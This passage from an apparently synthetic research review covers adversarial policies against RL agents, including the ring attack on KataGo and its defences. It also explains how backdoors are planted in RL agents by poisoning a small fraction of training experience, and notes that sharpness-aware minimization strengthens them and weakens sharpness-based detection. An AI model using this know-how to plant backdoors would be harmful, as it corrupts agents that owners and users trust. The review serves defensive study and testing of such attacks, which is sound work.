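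- Sumo Humans: two wrestlers meet, and the one still standing after the other falls wins.

Gleave and colleagues froze the victim's weights and trained the attacker with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim. The attacker received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

The table shows how often each kind of opponent won. The first two columns of results come from slides by Gleave and colleagues.

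| Game | Normal opponent | Adversarial opponent | Random or motionless opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% | 30% to 50% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% | under 1% |

The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. In Sumo Humans, the attacker would lose immediately if it fell, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against the other two victims the attacker did worse than the best normal opponents.

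### Strange opponents that pose no threat

A blocker that moves at random or exerts no force is also unlike anything the runner trained against. The runner still beat such blockers more than 99% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone did not make it fail. The result for Kick and Defend is less clear because a goalie also wins when the kicker misses, but the random and motionless goalies still won far less often than the trained one.

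Gleave and colleagues conclude that most of the victim agents they tested cope with unfamiliar observations unless those observations were optimised against them. Similarly, Kos and Song's Pong agent tolerated faint random noise but not faint adversarial perturbations.

### Hiding the opponent from the victim

To test whether the adversarial blocker won through some physical effect on the runner, the researchers replaced the runner's readings of the blocker's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game. They did not change the runner's network weights or the blocker's behaviour.

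Without accurate information about the blocker, the runner won 99% of its games against the adversarial blocker, up from 14%. Against a normal blocker it did worse, losing 78% of games instead of 47%. The adversarial blocker therefore won by affecting what the runner observed. The runner's network still worked, since the runner won nearly every game with the same weights once those few inputs changed.

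### What happened inside the network

The researchers also recorded the activations of the victims' policy networks, 128 numbers per time step. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how unusual the activations were in other games. The victims' activations were least likely against adversarial opponents, but only slightly more likely against random ones. The victims almost always beat random opponents in two of the three games, so unusual activations alone can't explain the failures. The researchers did not count silent units.

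The attack did poorly in a version of sumo with four-legged robots, where the victim receives 15 numbers about its opponent's position instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that more inputs make an agent more vulnerable. But the robots' bodies also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) found that agents with few inputs and a complete view of the environment were still vulnerable to opponents of this kind.

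### Retraining the runner

Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%, which shows that the runner's network could still learn. A runner that trained only against this blocker lost its skill against a normal one. When the runner trained against a mix of both, the normal blocker's win rate rose only from 48% to 57%.

The researchers then attacked a retrained runner in the same way. The new blocker still won 88% of games, this time by lying in the runner's path and tripping it. Retraining had evidently removed the first weakness, since the new blocker had to rely on physical contact.

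### An attack on a superhuman Go program

The humanoid robots were far from expert players, so their weakness might have come from limited skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

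KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores possible continuations. Visits measure the amount of search, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits per move.

They trained the attacker as follows:

1. Start with a network with random weights, let it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, and train it only on its own moves.
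2. Whenever the attacker searches ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Begin with an early, weaker version of KataGo. Switch to a stronger version each time the attacker wins often enough, and later give KataGo more search.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained the attacker's stray stones. After KataGo's last move before passing, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of these games. Wang and colleagues stopped this attack with a rule against early passing, then trained a second attacker against the protected program.

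Play that was merely odd was much less effective. The researchers tried four simple strategies, such as playing random moves and mirroring KataGo's moves. The best, playing random moves near the edge, won 45% of games as White against unprotected KataGo playing without search. None of the four worked well once KataGo used even four search visits per move.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The second attacker wins by creating a circular pattern. It places a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring at many points, but its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game. That estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

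With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. In ten decisive positions that KataGo had misplayed with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000 visits. In five positions from games against a stronger version, however, it found no winning move even with a billion visits.

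The attacker plays Go badly. It lost to a novice on the research team and ranked at about beginner level on a public server. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so an agent that beats ordinary opponents won't necessarily beat every opponent.

Humans can use the same strategy without a computer's help. After studying the attacker's games, a Go expert on the research team won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program then available on the server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players reproduced the attack against several programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt. The trained attacker did much worse when it faced programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

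### Three defences and new attackers

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved program, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2025) studies this defence and two others. The second alternates for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The third replaces KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

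| Defence | New attacker | KataGo-style defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| The same network | ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Further positions in training (May 2024 network) | ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
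| The same network | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| The same network | the same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

*Beyond the Board* (2024) describes a different kind of exploit, the gift attack, in which the attacker sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The attacker captures them, and KataGo tries to recapture but can't, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost. The attack works even though KataGo's network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves.

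All three defences made attacks require more computation or succeed less reliably. After nine rounds, the defended network beat nearly all the attackers it had trained against, and the separately trained attacker rarely won once the network used 4,096 visits. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network, and the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games when the network used far more search. The ring attacks differed in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but training against some versions did not reliably protect the network against others.

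### Possible causes of the blind spot

KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. The vision transformer's defeat is evidence that convolution is not the main cause. *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* reports that an earlier attempt to enlarge the neighbourhoods a convolutional network examines did not help either.

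Combining convolutional and transformer layers may still reduce the problem. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared a convolutional network with one that alternates the two kinds of layer. They played 720 games against the original ring attacker, starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. They did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, which would be the harder test, as Tseng and colleagues' results show.

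Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause of the vulnerability, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore positions with rings. But Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks on a million human games, and the convolutional one was still vulnerable. Self-play therefore can't be the whole explanation, though rings may be just as rare in human games.

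Dead units and lost plasticity are poor explanations for the original defeats, because the victims' weights did not change during the evaluation games. Long training might have left some dead units in KataGo's network, but the same network played superhuman Go against ordinary opponents.

Lost plasticity could still have limited the defences. The network in the nine-round experiment had trained for a long time before it first faced the ring attack, which might have made a general solution harder to learn. It did quickly learn to beat each attacker, which suggests it kept at least some plasticity. Training a fresh network on the same mixture of games would be a better test.

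### Rare positions and persistent opponents

The evidence suggests that such positions hardly ever arise in ordinary play. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. The ring attack may matter very little to someone who wants to analyse a normal game.

An opponent who wants to win can create the position in every game, however rarely it arises by chance, and can try again after losing. Even the attacker with a 4% win rate would have an 87% chance of winning at least once in 50 independent games. A human who lost to a ring would probably watch for one in the next game, but an agent with frozen weights would still have the same weakness.

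Finding a weakness can take a lot of computation. Training the original ring attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Exploiting the weakness afterwards can take little computation, as the human victories show.

Developers can look for such failures before an opponent does. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Gleave recommends attacking safety-critical agents as part of testing, because these opponents don't look dangerous and people would struggle to find them by hand. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that searches for situations that expose an agent's weaknesses, without training an attacker.

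Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or finding methods that generalise better from a few. They also suggest updating the agent while opponents are still learning to exploit it. Opponents would lose the advantage of a fixed target, but they could influence the agent's weights through the games they play.

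## Whether remedies for lost plasticity make tampering easier

No one planned KataGo's blind spot for rings, but someone who can interfere with an agent's training can deliberately plant a weakness, called a backdoor. A backdoored agent behaves normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in its observations. It then takes an action the attacker chose in advance.

*Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether plasticity interventions make backdoors easier to plant. These interventions are meant to keep agents able to learn, so they might also help an agent learn what an attacker wants.

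### How a backdoor differs from other attacks

In LunarLander, the trigger can be a false reading from a single sensor, and the target action can be firing the main engine. One backdoored lander scored 244 on average without the trigger. When the attacker used the trigger to keep the engine firing, the score fell to −883, compared with −175 for a lander that acts at random.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker alters a small part of the training experience, at most 0.4% in these experiments, so that the agent appears to earn extra reward for the target action when the trigger is present. The agent learns this association the same way it learns everything else, and its weights retain it after training. An adversarial perturbation instead exploits a weakness the network already has. The attacks on learning Atari agents were meant to make the agents play badly, whereas a backdoor attacker wants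 the agent to perform well most of the time so that nobody becomes suspicious.

Ma and colleagues therefore report two figures. The attack success rate is how often the agent takes the target action when the trigger appears. Ordinary performance is how well the agent does its real task, on a scale where 0 is a random policy's score and 1 is a target score.

### The 14,664 runs

The researchers trained PPO agents on nine tasks: four classic control problems such as cart-pole, two physics tasks (LunarLander and a two-legged walker) and three simulated robots. They planted 47 backdoors with four published attack methods, using three random seeds each. Some attacks took place during the agent's first training. Others retrained a finished agent, as someone could do after downloading it and before republishing it.

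There were 9,024 runs with one intervention or none, and 5,640 with one of five combinations. The seven interventions were shrink and perturb, weight decay, layer normalization and ReDo, all described earlier, and three others:

- Weight clipping keeps every weight within a fixed range. If the limit is 0.2, a weight of 0.7 becomes 0.2.
- Spectral normalization divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch a change in its input. Afterwards, the matrix can't make any change larger.
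- Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights at which small changes do little harm.

### How SAM works

Sharpness is the curvature of the loss landscape, which Lyle and colleagues linked to lost plasticity. SAM reduces it by minimising the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights:

min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, ε for a change to them, ρ for the largest change considered and L for the loss. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, break each update into four steps:

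1. Compute the gradient at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the gradient from step 3.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its loss is 50a² + 0.5b². The curvature is 100 along a and 1 along b. At a = 0.01 and b = 1, the gradient is (1, 1), so ordinary training pushes equally on both weights. With ρ = 0.014, step 2 moves the weights to about (0.02, 1.01), where the gradient is (2, 1.01). SAM therefore doubles the push on a, the sharply curved direction, and barely changes the push on b.

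### Results during and after first training

When the attacker tampered with initial training, the interventions changed attack success only modestly. Layer normalization had the largest effect, lowering attack success by about 9% on average, but it also reduced ordinary performance by over 30% on two tasks with rare rewards.

The interventions mattered more when the attacker retrained a finished agent. The table gives averages over the four attack methods.

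| Intervention | Attack success, classic control | Attack success, physics tasks | Attack success, robots | Ordinary performance, robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.736 | 0.234 | 0.178 | 0.745 |
| Shrink and perturb | 0.726 | 0.195 | 0.108 | 0.516 |
| Weight clipping | 0.604 | 0.276 | 0.096 | 0.544 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.631 | 0.243 | 0.157 | 0.565 |
| Weight decay | 0.720 | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.611 |
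| Layer normalization | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.125 | 0.568 |
| ReDo | 0.736 | 0.213 | 0.152 | 0.605 |
| SAM | 0.684 | 0.295 | 0.326 | 0.814 |

On the robots, every intervention except SAM weakened the backdoor but also made the agent worse at its real task. Ma and colleagues argue that the lost performance also hurts the attacker, because a clumsy agent attracts suspicion, but the owner still ends up with a worse robot. Without tampering, the same interventions barely changed average performance, which was 0.989 with no intervention and between 0.977 and 0.991 with one.

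Weight clipping raised attack success on the physics tasks, and SAM lowered it on the classic control tasks, so Ma and colleagues' conclusion that only SAM makes backdoors worse is too simple. In a follow-up test on the physics tasks with one attack method, attack success was 0.184 without an intervention and between 0.238 and 0.311 with weight clipping, depending on the limit. Ma and colleagues still describe weight clipping as a stable defence on these tasks. The high success rates on the classic tasks may be partly due to chance, because cart-pole has only two actions and an agent without a backdoor could match the target action about half the time.

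SAM's effect on the robots also varied by attack method. With one method, success rose from 0.344 to 0.778, which accounts for about three quarters of the average increase. With another, it fell slightly.

Three of the five combinations included SAM, and they raised attack success on the robots to 0.368, 0.417 and 0.418. The agents with the 0.418 rate also had an ordinary performance of 0.915, so their backdoors would have been harder to notice. But none of these three combinations clearly raised attack success on the other six tasks. The two combinations without SAM had attack success rates of 0.125 and 0.165 on the robots, so adding a second mitigating intervention did not increase protection.

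A smaller experiment used two other algorithms, DDPG and MADDPG, in two games with several agents. In all four comparisons, SAM again strengthened backdoors planted after training. Layer normalization greatly weakened backdoors planted during first training but had little effect on those planted afterwards.

An owner can't rely on the protective interventions, because whoever retrains a finished agent can choose how to do it. Ma and colleagues note that an attacker can switch off weight clipping or ReDo with little effect on the agent. Layer normalization and spectral normalization are harder to remove because the trained network depends on them.

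### Does lost plasticity protect an agent?

Without interventions, attacks on the robots succeeded 59.5% of the time during first training but 17.8% of the time afterwards. The physics tasks showed a similar drop. Ma and colleagues explain that a trained network is less flexible and has established behaviour that the backdoor must compete with. If so, losing plasticity can make an agent harder to corrupt, contrary to the claimed chain.

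This is only a possible reading. Success did not drop on the classic control tasks, and the researchers did not measure how well the trained networks could learn new targets. A finished agent also differs from a new one because it has a good policy to preserve, regardless of its plasticity.

### Why the interventions had different effects

To explain the results, Ma and colleagues tracked weight size, effective rank and sharpness. Backdoor attacks made all three fluctuate more. The gap between the highest and lowest values grew by 99% for weight size, 19% for effective rank and 635% for sharpness.

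Large weights can reduce plasticity by slowing learning. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that if normalization keeps a network's output the same when all its weights are tripled, the tripling cuts the gradients to a third. In the backdoored agents, a few weights became unusually large, which suggests that the backdoor depended on a small number of connections. Clipping those weights disrupts the backdoor, and the agent then has to rebuild it while also repairing its ordinary behaviour. Ma and colleagues call this activation pathway disruption, and think that ReDo and shrink-and-perturb have a milder version of this effect.

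ReDo could disrupt a backdoor because the units that carry it may be silent on ordinary data and so look dormant. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes image classifiers in which backdoored images activated neurons that were silent on clean images. The defence removed neurons, starting with the most dormant, until accuracy on clean images had dropped by more than 4%, by which point the backdoor no longer worked. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, however, ReDo reduced attack success only slightly or not at all.

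A second mechanism is overlap between gradients. Ma and colleagues compared the gradients for 64 states, one of which contained the trigger, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case a small update for one state leaves the loss on the other unchanged. In the case shown, the cosine between the trigger's gradient and the others was near 0 without an intervention and near 1 with spectral normalization. With spectral normalization, the backdoor and ordinary behaviour therefore use the same connections, and training on one disturbs the other. Falling rank caused similar interference between states in the collapsing PPO agents.

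The researchers call this mechanism representation space compression, although the interventions they assign to it (spectral normalization, weight decay and layer normalization) raised effective rank. They calculate that rank from the relative sizes of a weight matrix's singular values. Four equal values give a rank of 4, while values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give about 2.6. Spectral normalization divides all the values by the same number, which doesn't change the rank, so it must have raised the rank through its effect on later training.

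The third mechanism, backdoor gradient amplification, is meant to explain SAM. The trigger is rare and carries a large reward, so learning it creates a sharply curved direction in the loss landscape, like weight a in the example. SAM strengthens the updates in that direction. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, it multiplies the influence of a backdoor example by

1 + ρ · λ · ‖r‖² / ‖g‖³

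Here λ is the curvature along the backdoor direction, g is the gradient for the whole batch, and r is the part of g perpendicular to that direction. If a is the backdoor direction in the example, the factor is 1.5. The proof assumes that all backdoor examples push the weights in exactly the same direction and that the curvature along this direction is separate from the rest. It uses nothing specific to backdoors, so SAM should also strengthen the learning of a rare but genuine event that meets the same conditions. The proof does not explain why SAM lowered attack success on the classic control tasks.

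### SAM against other kinds of disturbance

SAM has made agents more robust in other settings. In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) trained agents on fixed recordings of three simulated robots after altering 30% of the data. Adding SAM to an algorithm called IQL raised the average score from 34.5 to 44.4 under random changes and from 22.5 to 36.0 under adversarial ones. Adding it to RIQL, a version of IQL designed for corrupted data, helped in only eight of twelve comparisons. Each result is based on three random seeds.

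These results are more consistent with those of Ma and colleagues than they first appear. In both studies, SAM helped agents perform their real task after training on tampered data. The altered recordings contained no trigger tied to a chosen action, so SAM had no hidden behaviour to strengthen. Xu and Chen also applied SAM only to the network that estimates state values, because using it on the actor alone reduced performance.

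Lee and Yoon studied changes to an agent's actions, environment and rewards. In a simple navigation task, a standard PPO agent took the shortest path through a narrow gap, where a slight movement error could cause a collision. An agent trained with SAM kept further from the obstacles. Lee and Yoon reason that changing a policy's weights changes the actions it chooses, so a policy that keeps its return under small weight changes should also keep it under small action errors. They report consistent benefits on three simulated robots, but they did not study false observations.

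*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) proposes using SAM as part of a defence, while retraining a network to weaken a backdoor. Whether SAM helps the attacker or the defender may therefore depend on who controls the retraining data.

### Abnormal sharpness as a warning

Because sharpness fluctuated so much during the attacks, Ma and colleagues suggest monitoring it during training to detect backdoors. They did not build a detector or measure how often one would raise a false alarm. A single threshold would not work for every task, since sharpness ranged from about −2 to 3 in one Hopper experiment and from about −26,000 to 36,000 in one HalfCheetah experiment. Other causes of abnormal sharpness are poorly understood.

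SAM strengthened backdoors on the robots more than any other intervention did, but it also reduced the sharpness caused by backdoor attacks to about 2% on average. A warning based on sharpness would therefore be weakest with SAM.

Defenders can also examine the network's activations. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) found that some neurons in a backdoored agent responded significantly differently when the trigger was in view than when the goal was in view. A defender who has never seen the trigger would still need a way to recognise such unusual activity.

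### The missing test of dormancy and robustness

No published study appears to measure dormancy or plasticity together with adversarial robustness in the same agent. *Angel or Demon* comes close, but it tests planted triggers, not random noise or perturbations crafted against an untampered network. Its main experiments use small networks with 64 units per hidden layer, and it does not report how many units were dormant. The networks use tanh, which is steepest around zero, so a unit with almost no output can still receive a strong gradient. ReDo's weak effect in these networks is therefore little evidence about dead ReLU units.

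Bordne and Biedenkapp measured plasticity under random sensor and action noise, without an attacker. *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counted dormant units in PPO agents that controlled simulated flying robots, and tested the agents in wind, which pushes the robot off course but doesn't falsify its readings.

If a dead unit outputs zero on every observation the attacker can produce, it can't by itself make an agent whose weights are fixed easier to mislead, because deleting it would change neither the agent's actions nor the gradient the attacker uses. Dead units could still matter if a perturbation activates them, as the backdoored images did in *Fine-Pruning*, or if losing them during training left the agent with a more fragile policy.

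Researchers could test the first possibility by deleting the dormant units from a frozen agent and repeating the attack. If the agent became harder to mislead, the attack had been working partly through those units. To test the second, they would need to train matched agents with and without an intervention that keeps units active, freeze their weights, and attack both. A difference in robustness might still have another cause, because interventions such as ReDo and layer normalization change more than the number of active units.
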